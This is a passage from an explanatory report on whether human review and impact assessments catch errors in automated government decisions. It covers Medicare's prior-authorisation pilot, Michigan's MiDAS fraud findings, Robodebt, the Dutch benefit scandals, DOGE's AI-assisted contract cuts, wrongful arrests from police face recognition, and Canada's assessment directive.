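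Review also takes time. CMS wants an answer within three days, but EFF found one request that had waited 83 days. The Office of Sen. Cantwell reports figures from the University of Washington's medical system, where urgent approvals that used to take one day were taking 15 to 20 days in April. The companies mostly blamed a rushed start. In Ohio, the contractor, Innovaccer, told CMS it would approve every request automatically until the software worked. Override and reversal rates don't measure the harm to a patient in pain who waits three weeks for a correct approval.

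The first study of the trial's effects appeared in *JAMA*, a medical journal, in October 2026. Researchers compared health records from the six states with those from the rest of the country, over the two years before the launch and the six months after it, according to the University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use*. Steroid injections for back pain fell by 15% and the other targeted services by about 20%. The drop in injections shrank from about 21% in the first quarter to 9% in the second, perhaps because doctors learned what the companies wanted to see. Use of services that CMS had planned to include but left out did not decline, which suggests the new requirement caused the drop.

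The researchers could not tell whether the lost care was wasteful or necessary. The study also does not test clinician review, because every request in the six states was subject to the same rule. Such a test would require CMS to publish how often clinicians reversed the software's decisions in each state, and how often patients appealed and won. Lawmakers requested appeal rates and other figures in a June letter (Office of Rep. DelBene, 2026).

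### The people who never appeal

In Medicare Advantage, nearly nine in ten denials go unchallenged. Some patients accept a correct denial or find another treatment. Others are too ill to appeal, do not know they can, or depend on a doctor whose office has no time for it. Hospitals in Washington told their trade association that they had hired extra staff to handle WISeR's paperwork, but a small practice may be unable to do the same. Yaver (2026) argues in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?* that such barriers delay critical care for the patients who need it most.

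Denial counts leave out patients whose doctors never send a request, and these patients may account for some of the missing injections in the *JAMA* study. Under WISeR, people can appeal once Medicare has refused to pay a claim, so a patient who gives up on a procedure before having it has nothing to appeal.

Appeals also correct mistakes in only one direction. A claimant whose benefits stop has a reason to object, but someone whose fraud the software missed does not. Lobna Hemid's case is worse, because the police received a score that wrongly indicated she was fairly safe. A woman in her position may not know that the score is wrong until her husband attacks her again, when it is too late for an appeal to help.

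An agency that relies on appeals should therefore recheck a random sample of the decisions nobody challenged, as the inspector general did with Medicare Advantage denials. If the sample contains many errors, a low appeal rate means people are leaving wrong decisions unchallenged. The agency can then reopen similar cases without waiting for complaints.

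## Inquiries into benefit systems that wrongly accused people

Official inquiries and lawsuits can often explain why nobody stopped wrong decisions, whereas rechecking a sample of decisions can usually show only how many were wrong. Inquiries and lawsuits have examined benefit systems in Michigan, Australia and the Netherlands that went on accusing innocent people for years. In some cases, nobody checked the software's conclusion. In others, an official checked it but lacked the information or the authority to reject it. In still others, people spotted the problem and reported it to superiors who did nothing.

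Because governments mostly investigate disasters, these cases cannot show whether a particular weakness makes a disaster more likely. Suppose 20 of 1,000 benefit systems end in scandal, and inquiries find that in 18 of the 20 the reviewers could not see why the software had flagged a file. If reviewers in 900 of the 1,000 systems have this problem, the scandal rate is 2% with or without it. If only 300 systems have it, 6% of those end in scandal, compared with about 0.3% of the others. Nobody counts how many systems have the problem overall. Michigan's records do, however, allow a rough comparison between decisions made with and without staff involvement.

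### Michigan's fraud findings with and without staff

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The software looked for mismatches between claimants' records and the wages their employers reported, then sent the claimants a questionnaire. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC* (2020), the software recorded a finding of deliberate fraud if a claimant did not reply within 10 days online or 14 days by post. It did the same for claimants who chose certain multiple-choice answers, even if they indicated that they had not meant to give false information. It could not assess intent. The agency then demanded the money back with a penalty of two to four times the amount, and took any unpaid sums from people's tax refunds and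 wages.

The agency switched off fully automated fraud findings in August 2015 and later rechecked the old cases. Associated Press (2017) reported an error rate of 93% in the first results, which covered 22,427 findings made by the software alone. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) reports the final results, which cover 62,784 findings that people had not appealed.

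| Who made the fraud finding | Findings rechecked | Share reversed | Reversals (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

The agency reversed the software's own findings about twice as often as those involving investigators, but this does not prove that investigators halved the errors, because they did not receive a random set of cases. If the software tended to refer cases in which the claimant had replied or the employer had supplied details, those cases may have had better evidence from the start.

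Michigan's figures also count only fraud findings and leave out everyone whom an investigator cleared, so they can't be used to work out how many of the software's errors investigators caught. Suppose the software sent investigators 1,000 flags and 850 were wrong, the same share as among the findings it made on its own. If investigators confirmed all 150 real frauds, and 44% of everything they confirmed was wrong, they must have confirmed about 118 wrong flags and cleared the other 732, which is 86% of the errors. But if only 44% of the flags they received were wrong, they could have confirmed every flag, caught no errors, and produced the same figure.

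Court records suggest that staff had little room to catch errors. They had to apply the same "logic trees", or decision rules, as the software, which required a finding of fraud when a claimant had not answered the questionnaire. In Michelle Davison's case, employees' names appear beside almost every step in the log. The agency sent the questionnaire to an address where, she testified, she no longer lived, and a later notice came back as undeliverable. When she phoned in December 2014 and gave a new address, the agency did not resend the questionnaire. It issued another fraud finding the next month, and she did not win her appeal until 2017.

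The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives the reasons for 6,872 reversals in an interim count of cases with some staff involvement. In 72% of them, the agency had spread a quarter's wages evenly over its weeks, so someone who worked in January and claimed benefits in March appeared to have worked while claiming. The U.S. Department of Labor later disallowed this method. An investigator who followed it would have repeated the error. In another 15%, the agency reached the claimant and learned something new, which suggests that a phone call before the decision could have prevented about one in seven of these errors. In 5%, there had been no overpayment.

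The agency reversed the wage-averaging cases unless the employer supplied weekly figures, and many employers didn't, so some reversals did not show that the claimant was innocent. Most people whose findings it reversed had been overpaid but had not intended to cheat. For them the main harm was the accusation and the penalty.

It is also unclear how much staff did in the cases that supposedly involved them. In one claimant's case, an agency witness testified that an examiner had made the fraud findings, but according to the log, the software completed the last steps within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

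CSG, a consulting firm that advised the agency, had recommended that examiners review the software's proposed decisions. Under its plan, an examiner who disagreed with the software would have needed a manager's approval. The firm also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination", though that reluctance might have protected some claimants.

Appeals left most of the errors uncorrected. They resolved 4,955 fraud findings, about 7% of the total. The agency rechecked its findings and reversed roughly 70% of those that nobody had appealed. Many claimants learned of the accusation only after the 30-day appeal deadline, because the notices had gone to old addresses or to online accounts they no longer used. In January 2024 a state court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment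 Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*).

The agency told Michigan Public (*State review*, 2016) that trained staff had decided every fraud case since August 2015, contacting the claimant or employer if they needed more information. Rechecking these newer findings in the same way as the earlier ones would be a fairer test of human review. In 2021 a lawyer told Bridge Michigan that people still called every day with problems like the old ones. Those calls are a reason to do the recheck, but they don't provide an error rate.

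### Income averaging in Australia

From 2015, Australia's Department of Human Services used the Robodebt scheme to compare the income that benefit recipients had reported each fortnight with annual figures from the tax office. The system divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight, as the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains.

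A hypothetical student earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, from July to December, and claims no benefit. In January she stops work to study, claims a benefit for the next 13 fortnights and truthfully reports no income. Her income for the tax year is $26,000, which the system spreads evenly as $1,000 a fortnight, including the fortnights when she was on benefit. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of fortnightly income above $150, she appears to have been overpaid $425 in each of those fortnights, and the system would calculate a debt of $5,525 although she owes nothing.

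Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the later inquiry, points out in The Conversation that students were especially exposed because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide. The department invited people to disprove the averaged figure and demanded repayment if they could not. Some debts dated from 2010–11, so a person might have needed payslips more than five years old.

The department had previously used staff to investigate possible overpayments. Information Age reports that full automation was meant to start as many cases in a week as the department usually started in a year. The Royal Commission, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, called the removal of people a key factor in the harm.

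Restoring human review would have helped only if the reviewer could depart from the formula. Services Australia, which now runs the payments, lists a "manual intervention" programme among the scheme's versions, so staff involvement alone evidently did not make the method sound. A useful reviewer would have needed fortnightly figures from an employer or a bank, and permission to drop the debt when those figures were missing. Meeting those requirements would have slowed the scheme and reduced the savings the government expected.

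### Warnings that did not stop the software

LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, reports that in November 2014, before Robodebt began, lawyers advised the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, that averaging "did not accord with legislation". But the budget proposal that a Cabinet committee approved in March 2015 mentioned neither averaging nor the legal problem. Like an impact assessment, a budget proposal should tell the people who can stop a plan about its risks. The process failed at that step, after officials had identified the risk.

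People who challenged their debts at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal also exposed the flaw. According to The Canberra Times, the Royal Commission found that the Department of Human Services "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions" and continued averaging. Neither department appealed to the tribunal's second tier, where the cases would have become public. Each ruling therefore helped one person while the system kept making the same mistake with others. If an agency had counted these rulings as successful appeals, the tribunal would have appeared to be a working safeguard.

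In January 2017, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent watchdog, began to investigate. The Royal Commission found that a senior official did not mention the 2014 advice at a meeting that month. The Ombudsman later received the advice with a false explanation that the departments had since changed the plan. In April 2017, the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with the law. The department, which had paused the scheme, then resumed it. The scheme ran until shortly after the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised in September 2019 that averaging was unlawful. Even an independent reviewer can end up prolonging a scheme if the agency controls the evidence.

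The National Anti-Corruption Commission found in 2026 that this official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, and that another had intentionally misled the social services department while the budget proposal was being prepared. It classed both acts as serious corrupt conduct and found none by the other four people it investigated. Ordinary training about automation bias would not have prevented either deception.

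Michigan's warnings also came from inside the agency. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* summarises an agency lawyer's testimony that his advice against the fraud rules "went unheeded". He was a defendant, so he had a reason to stress his objections, and it is unclear which director received them. The agency's director acted on another warning, switching off the automated findings after staff told her that the software was accusing people too often, but by then it had been running for almost two years.

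Other Michigan staff heard from claimants but could not help them. The manager who collected overpayments had no power to stop collection, even if a finding looked wrong. When people called her unit about an appeal, staff told them to hang up and call customer service, because the agency did not allow transfers between its toll-free numbers.

The appeals process later helped the agency's supervisors in court. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a federal appeals court gave two of them immunity from the remaining claims. It held that they had broken no clearly established law, partly because the four remaining plaintiffs had received notices and could have appealed before losing any money. The court did not decide whether the questionnaires and notices were constitutional. The ruling supports one part of Green's argument, that a safeguard can protect officials from blame even when it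 does little for most of the people it covers.

The Australian Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. None of the 57 recommendations in the Commission's *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) would require a person to approve each automated decision. Several would make warnings harder to ignore by requiring officials to attach legal advice to budget proposals, bring important tribunal rulings to senior managers and respond to feedback from frontline staff. The Commission also recommended letting independent experts examine the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions, and giving a public body the power to audit them.

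### Dutch officials who saw a flag without the reasons

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, human officials took part in the decisions. About 583,000 households receive the benefit, which covers part of the cost of formal childcare. Ministers told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that the tax authority's benefits office ran a risk model every month from April 2013 to November 2019 to choose applications for a manual check. An official then examined each chosen application. According to a report to the Eerste Kamer (2024), the upper house, the office then paid the original amount or an adjusted one, depending on the official's conclusion.

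Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* found that these officials received no information about why the model had given an application a high risk score. They could check a parent's contracts and invoices but not judge whether the reason for suspicion was sound. A high score with no explanation may also have led some to look harder for mistakes.

One reason was nationality. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the data protection authority, investigated the office and concluded in July 2020 that using applicants' nationality in the model was unlawful and discriminatory. It later fined the finance minister €2.75 million for several violations. According to the authority, the office had used nationality as an indicator from at least March 2016 to October 2018, and had also kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities without a legal basis. A later letter to the Tweede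 Kamer identified the age of a person's citizen service number as another indicator that raised the same problem, since recent immigrants would tend to have newer numbers.

Removing the nationality indicator protected everyone at once. Even if officials had cleared every innocent parent, non-Dutch parents would still have faced more checks and waited longer for their money. Telling officials about the indicator might have prompted some to object, but in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, AI advice still influenced hiring and banking professionals who could see that the AI penalised foreigners.

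The model was also only part of the scandal. For years the tax authority interpreted the law so strictly that parents could have to repay a whole year's benefit over a small shortfall in their own contribution. An official who correctly found such a shortfall could still ruin the family by applying the rule.

An impact assessment might have exposed the use of nationality before any official reviewed a case. European privacy law has its own version, the data protection impact assessment. According to a letter to the Tweede Kamer, the benefits office had not adequately described the model's privacy risks in one, and managers did not adopt the assessment until March 2021. That was almost eight years after the model's launch and eight months after the office had permanently abandoned it, too late to do more than document the harm. The scandal later prompted reforms to how Dutch agencies assess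 algorithms.

### Student grants and a second round of selection

In another Dutch case, the human step made the unfairness worse. DUO, the agency that pays student grants, gives more money to students who live away from their parents. From 2010 to 2023 it used a simple risk profile to look for students who falsely claimed to have moved out, according to Algorithm Audit's *Kwantitatieve en kwalitatieve analyse CUB-proces*. The profile scored students on their type of education, age and the distance between their address and their parents'. Computable, a technology magazine, reports that students with a non-European migration background scored higher on these criteria and that the data protection authority found no objective justification for the criteria.

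Staff, who had information that the profile lacked, then chose which of the students to investigate or visit at home. A letter to the Tweede Kamer gives examples of their criteria, which sound sensible: living in a student house was a reason not to visit, while an address that was not a residence was a reason to visit. When asked about a finding that manual selection had nevertheless strengthened the bias, the education minister told the Tweede Kamer that research by the accounting firm PwC had reached the same conclusion.

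The disparities from the two steps could multiply. For example, the profile might flag 100 of 1,000 students in one group and 200 of 1,000 in another. If staff then visit 30% of the flagged students in the first group and 45% in the second, they make 30 and 90 visits. The gap grows from twofold to threefold, even though every visited student went through human review.

Such a result can arise without prejudice. Students who lived near their parents did misuse the grant more often, but staff picked those living within two kilometres more often than their risk scores warranted. The likely cause was the agency's selection criteria, which seem to have counted the same suspicion twice. The reverse happened in Allegheny County, where call screeners narrowed a racial gap in the software's recommendations.

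### Language models and American spending cuts

The same weaknesses appeared outside benefit systems in 2025, when the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, used language models to look for contracts and grants to cancel. In both cases, officials could point to people who had reviewed the output.

At the Department of Veterans Affairs, a DOGE engineer wrote a program that used an AI model to decide which contracts the department could do without and labelled them "munchable". ProPublica obtained the code and found that the model received only the first 10,000 characters of each contract and that its instructions did not define which medical services were essential. The engineer acknowledged errors but said that staff had later corrected them. According to *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool To 'Munch' Veterans Affairs Contracts*, Talking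 Points Memo's republished version of the investigation, the engineer also said that the department had ended no contract "without human review". The department told ProPublica that contracting experts and senior staff reviewed each decision several times.

Many employees said they could not see who had made the final decisions. The department reported cancelling nearly 600 contracts but refused to give lawmakers or ProPublica the details. Without the original list and the reviewers' changes, nobody outside the department can calculate what share of the tool's errors the reviewers caught. The case shows that the tool was badly designed and that the claim of review is unverified, but it does not prove that the review failed.

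The record is much stronger for the National Endowment for the Humanities, an agency that funds research, museums and education. *Judge Rules DOGE's Cuts to Humanities Grants Were Unconstitutional* (Reader Supported News) reports that DOGE staff asked ChatGPT to find grants that promoted diversity, equity and inclusion, but didn't define the term for it. The government then ended more than 1,400 grants. Grantees sued, and the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2026) ruled in their favour after examining emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony.

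People who understood the grants had given their views. The American Historical Association's *Important Win in NEH Lawsuit* lists a spreadsheet with agency staff's annotations among the evidence. But the court found that DOGE staff overrode the agency leaders' recommendations, according to the law firm LCW, and that they had no legal authority to decide which grants to end. More than a year after the government sent the termination notices, the court ordered it to withdraw them.

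The officials in charge wanted to cut these grants and used the chatbot to help do it, so automation bias does not explain the outcome well. A rule that a human must make the final decision would not have stopped them, since humans did make it. To protect the grantees, the rule would have had to give that decision to the agency's own leaders, whom Congress had made responsible for the grants, and prevent anyone else from overruling them.

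## Police face recognition and the rule that a person must confirm the match

Police forces that use face recognition usually have a rule that a match is only a lead, which officers must confirm before they arrest anyone. American police have still arrested at least 15 people after false matches, and in many of these cases an officer or a witness had looked at a photo and wrongly confirmed the match. Detroit now also requires independent evidence.

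### How a search works

The police start with a probe image, such as a still from a shop's security camera. The software compares the face with a database, often of photos taken at earlier arrests, gives each stored photo a similarity score, and returns a ranked list of candidates. Police can limit the length of the list and set a threshold, the lowest score a candidate needs to appear on it. An examiner looks through the list and may pass one candidate to the investigator.

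If the culprit is not in the database, every candidate is wrong. A high threshold will then usually produce an empty list, while a low one will produce a list of innocent people who look like the culprit. But a high threshold also excludes some correct matches, especially when the probe image is dark or blurred.

### Why a second look adds little

When the software picks the wrong person, it tends to pick someone who closely resembles the culprit. An officer who compares the two photos is looking for a resemblance that the software has already selected for. Automation bias can make the officer even more likely to see one.

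People are also bad at matching the faces of strangers. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) asked people to check candidate lists that software had drawn from a large database of passport photos. Students got more than half of the adult faces wrong. Passport officers who used the system in their daily work did no better. Highly trained facial examiners beat both groups by 20 percentage points but still made many mistakes.

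Examiners do better when they have plenty of time. In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (2018), Phillips, Yates and colleagues gave people difficult pairs of photos and asked how sure they were that each pair showed the same person. Given one matching and one non-matching pair, the median examiner would rate the matching pair higher 93% of the time, compared with 68% for the median student and 50% for guessing. The examiners had three months and could use their usual tools. Combining one examiner's ratings with the best software's was more accurate than combining two examiners' ratings, so a person can add something to the software. But those examiners made their ratings without seeing the software's answer.

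If police put the software's candidate in a line-up with five people who look less like the culprit, the witness will probably choose the candidate, guilty or not. The choice may therefore add little new evidence, even though the witness saw the crime.

As an invented example, suppose police run 1,000 searches and the top candidate is guilty in half of them. An officer comparing photos accepts 90% of the guilty candidates and 50% of the innocent lookalikes. A witness then picks 80% of the remaining guilty candidates and 60% of the remaining innocent ones. Phone records would place 60% of the guilty candidates near the crime but only 2% of the innocent ones, so they would rule out a much larger share of innocent people than the officer or the witness would.

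| Check | Guilty people left | Innocent people left | Share innocent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| Officer compares photos | 450 | 250 | 36% |
| Officer, then line-up | 360 | 150 | 29% |
| Officer, then phone records | 270 | 5 | 2% |

The line-up catches few wrong matches because the witness makes the same mistake as the software and the officer. The phone records catch many more, since looking like the culprit does not make someone more likely to have been near the crime. But with the phone records check, police would have to find other evidence against 180 of the 450 guilty people or let them go.

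### Wrongful arrests in the United States

Yu and Wessler's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* lists 14 people whom American police wrongly arrested between 2019 and 2025 after relying on a false match. The list comes from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which has represented some of them. It does not include Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested for check fraud in 2024. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed he had not been at the bank, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

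Other counts are lower. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026) lists at least nine documented cases as of March 2026. All these figures are minimums, because a case becomes known only if the person finds out about the search and a lawyer or journalist takes it up.

One of the 14, Kimberlee Williams, is a grandmother from Oklahoma who had never been to Maryland. The ACLU's account of her case, which gives her side of it, shows how one search can come to look like several pieces of evidence:

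1. In December 2019 and January 2020, someone impersonated bank customers in three Maryland counties and withdrew thousands of dollars.
2. A bank investigator sent a security-camera image to a national email list of police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran a face search and replied with Williams's name and photo.
3. The bank investigator told police in the first county that face recognition software had identified her, but not who had run the search or how.
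4. The investigator told police in the other two counties only that the suspect had been "recognized" as Williams, who was already a suspect in the first county.
5. Detectives compared the photos and thought the two women looked alike. They did not check whether Williams had been in Maryland, or follow up a name on one of the fraudulent checks.
6. They obtained arrest warrants without telling the court about the face search.

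In June 2021, guards at a military base in Oklahoma found the warrants during a routine identity check and detained her. She spent six months in jail and lost her job. Detectives had looked at the match, as the usual rule requires. Another detective comparing the same photos might well have agreed with them, but her social media posts, tagged with locations in Oklahoma, could have cleared her.

Written warnings have not prevented such arrests. In most of the known cases, police had been told that a match was not enough for an arrest but made one anyway, according to the ACLU of Maryland. At least seven of the 14 arrests on the ACLU's list followed a line-up that the search had tainted.

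The practice of arresting people on a match alone extends beyond the known wrongful arrests. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) used police records to investigate what officers did after a match. According to Fortune's *Police continue to use facial recognition software despite evidence of racial bias* (2025), the investigation's main finding was that 15 departments in 12 states had arrested suspects without any other evidence, contrary to local standards. In most cases, officers had failed to take basic steps such as checking alibis. This shows that departments break the rule that a match is only a lead, but not how often the people they arrested were innocent.

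Courts have begun to enforce a minimum standard. In November 2026, the federal judge in Osorio's case ruled that the US Constitution forbids arrests based only on an "uncorroborated conclusion by AI", which let the lawsuit against the detective go ahead. But a tainted line-up may still count as corroboration, as it did in a Detroit woman's case a year earlier.

### Detroit before and after the settlement

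Detroit's police bought face recognition software in 2017 and used it for almost two years without a policy specific to it. The policy the city's police board approved in 2019 contained both parts of the usual rule. According to BridgeDetroit, an analyst had to verify each match and a supervisor had to approve it, and officers could never arrest someone on a match alone.

In February 2023, with that policy in force, police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking. They had run an image from a gas station's video through the software and put an old photo of her in a line-up, and the victim picked her. Because they also had the line-up, the police had technically followed the rule against relying on a match alone. A judge dismissed her lawsuit in August 2025, ruling that her lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause (Michigan Public, 2025).

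Robert Williams, whom Detroit police had arrested in January 2020 over a theft from a watch shop, won much stronger protections. In his case, the person who picked his photo had not even seen the theft, only the security video. The city paid him $300,000 and accepted new rules, set out in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024):

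- Police cannot arrest someone on a match and a line-up alone. They need additional "independent reliable evidence".
- Before a photo line-up, a supervisor must make sure that independent evidence already links the suspect to the crime. The witness must have seen the culprit in person, and the officer showing the photos must not know which one is the suspect's.
- Two examiners and a supervisor must sign off on each match, and two commanders must approve any arrest that follows.
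- Prosecutors must receive a report on the search, including any flaws in the probe image.

The city cannot weaken these protections for four years, and the court can enforce them. The rules also limit searches to violent crimes and serious home invasions, and ban searches from mobile devices. Federal immigration officers run mobile searches with an app called Mobile Fortify.

Detroit's police now rarely use the software. They ran 136 searches in 2021 and 100 in 2023, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. BridgeDetroit reports 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025. Only one of those nine produced a lead, whereas about 69 of the 115 searches in 2020 produced a possible match. The Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2026) records one search between January and 12 April 2026.

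The ACLU lists no wrongful arrests in Detroit after Woodruff's, but five elsewhere between August 2024 and August 2025. A woman arrested in Detroit in 2024 blames face recognition in a lawsuit, but police told Michigan Public (2025) that they had not used it in her case.

This is encouraging, but the numbers are too small to show that the new evidence rule worked. Detroit had three known wrongful arrests before the settlement. Its police ran 351 searches in 2020, 2021 and 2023 alone, so fewer than one in 100 searches led to a known wrongful arrest. At that rate, the 38 searches since the start of 2024 would have led to about 0.3 wrongful arrests under the old rules. A recent wrongful arrest might also not be public yet, since Kimberlee Williams's case took almost five years to reach the ACLU's list.

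The effects of the different changes are also hard to separate. In August 2023, after Woodruff's arrest, the police chief had already barred face recognition photos from line-ups, and a revised policy required two commanders to approve arrests. Part of the fall in searches may therefore have come before the settlement. The police attribute the fall to the stricter rules, which may have prevented harm mainly by making searches not worth the effort.

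If so, the rules have probably also made the police miss some correct leads. The chief told the police board in August 2023 that the software had helped officers identify and arrest 16 murder suspects that year, Bridge Michigan reported. Nobody has shown how many of those arrests police could have made without it, or whether more murders have gone unsolved since.

The police audit required by the settlement may contain better evidence. It had to cover every arrest and warrant between February 2017 and August 2023 that followed a face recognition lead. Auditors had to record whether police had held a line-up and what independent evidence they had, and to tell prosecutors about cases with no independent evidence. The police say they have finished the audit, but they did not immediately give BridgeDetroit a summary. They have no figures on how many searches have led to an arrest. Their weekly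 reports count searches that broke the policy (none in 2025 or early 2026), which measures compliance but not harm.

### Thresholds and human checks in Britain

British police run about 25,000 face searches a month on the Police National Database, which holds some 19 million photos of people in custody, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). A trained operator and then an investigating officer must look at each possible match and seek other evidence before acting on it.

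The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the software behind these searches using photos of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 images. It measured how often the software found people who were in the database and how often it returned a match for people who were not.

| Threshold | Right person found | Wrong person returned (everyone) | Black women | White women |
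|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% |

The laboratory also estimated who would appear as the top candidate in these failed searches if police searched for people in proportion to arrests. At a threshold of 0.70, Asian men would make up 27% of the wrong top candidates, although, based on the arrest figures the laboratory used, they would be only about 7% of the people searched for.

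Real error rates could be higher or lower. The volunteers' photos were mostly clear, while police often have to use poor images, and the real database is about 100 times larger.

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the council reversed the order a month later.

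At 25,000 searches a month, that difference is about 10,500 searches. To judge whether the higher threshold was worthwhile, the council needed to know how many of the lost leads were correct, but the published figures do not include that number. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7% of the correct matches, but the loss could be much greater with blurred images.

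The Home Office and the council would not reveal the current threshold, but the Home Office says the software finds the right person in more than 99% of searches when that person is in the database. In the laboratory's test, the software reached that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower, where the bias was large.

The authorities relied on human checks to deal with the bias. They reissued training and guidance, and the police updated their impact assessments but kept using the software. The Home Office said the police were confident that existing practices protected the public. But the laboratory had not tested those practices, and the Home Office's response gives no error rate for the officers who carry them out.

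Even officers who catch most wrong matches might not remove the disparity. Suppose they reject 80% of wrong candidates, whatever the candidate's race. At a threshold of 0.80, the rate of wrong matches would fall from 9.9% to about 2% in searches for Black women, and from 0.1% to 0.02% in searches for white women. Both rates would fall, but the rate for Black women would still be about 100 times higher. To close the gap, officers would have to reject almost every wrong candidate in searches for Black women.

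By November 2025, police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, which could mean that the requirement to find other evidence works well. But the forces were reporting on themselves, and nobody knows how many people they have questioned because of a false match. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, was in regular contact with the Home Office and the police but had not heard about the bias until the week before the results came out, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

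The Home Office has bought new software that it says can run without significant differences between groups, and planned to start testing it in police work in early 2026. It has also asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces use the current system. An inspection could fill the gap in the laboratory's evidence by measuring how often officers accept wrong candidates.

### Is independent evidence a better safeguard?

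A rule requiring independent evidence probably prevents more wrongful arrests than one requiring a person to confirm the match, mainly because independent evidence may not repeat the original mistake. The American cases fit this explanation. Officers who compared photos and witnesses who viewed line-ups repeatedly confirmed false matches, but alibis, fingerprints or travel records could have exposed several of them.

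Independent evidence is also easier for someone else to check than a signature, which shows only that an officer agreed with the software. On Detroit's form, the investigator states what else links the suspect to the crime, such as DNA, fingerprints or phone records, and a commander or prosecutor can ask to see it. The rule still depends on enforcement. Osorio was arrested even though, according to his complaint, Florence's police policy already treated matches as leads only.

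The evidence for this conclusion is much weaker than a controlled trial would provide. The known cases are all failures, so they cannot show how many guilty people were correctly identified after a second look, or how many of them police would have had to release under the stricter rule. Detroit changed several things at once and then almost stopped running face recognition searches. Its unpublished audit could provide a better test if researchers compared how often charges failed in cases with and without independent evidence.

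## What published impact assessments show and whether they changed systems

Published assessments have given outsiders useful information, but hardly any can be tied to a change in a system. Amsterdam is the clearest case of a government dropping a flawed system, and the decisive evidence there came from a live trial, after the city had tested the software for bias and corrected it.

### How many Canadian systems have an assessment

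Canada has the longest record, though departments were slow to submit assessments. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cites an early Globe and Mail report that departments had submitted only one, from the Treasury Board itself. There were five by 2022, when three of the officials who oversee the directive wrote a review of it. The Conversation's *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians* later put the number at 18. Kaye's *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* counts 22 by August 2024, nearly half of them from the immigration department. More have followed, including one for facial recognition in the passport programme in August 2025.

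The government uses far more AI than that. In November 2025 it published its first AI register, which covers over 400 systems at 42 institutions (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*, 2025). Das, Tessono and colleagues analysed all 409 entries in *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026). About 39% of the systems, roughly 160, were in production, and another 44% were in development.

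Comparing 22 assessments with 409 systems exaggerates the gap, because the directive covers only systems that help make administrative decisions. Many of the registered systems translate documents, search files or answer staff questions. Das and colleagues found that departments used 86% of the systems internally. Internal tools can still affect the public. One entry describes software that picks out "essential details" for officers who review applications to hire foreign workers.

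Someone would have to check each system against the directive's scope to work out how many assessments are missing, and the register doesn't make this easy. The law professor Teresa Scassa suggested linking each entry to its assessment, noting that the government's portal holds only some of the assessments (Scassa, in *Canada's proposed AI Register*). The fields that Das and colleagues describe include the vendor and the data sources but no such link. The entries also rarely explain how staff learn to interpret a system's output or recognise its failures, so readers usually cannot judge the human review.

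### Gaps in the Canadian directive

In the 2022 *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, Bitar, Hall and Deshaies blamed the low number of assessments on the pandemic and the exemption for older systems, but also thought many institutions might not know the directive existed. The Treasury Board had not disciplined anyone for breaking the directive.

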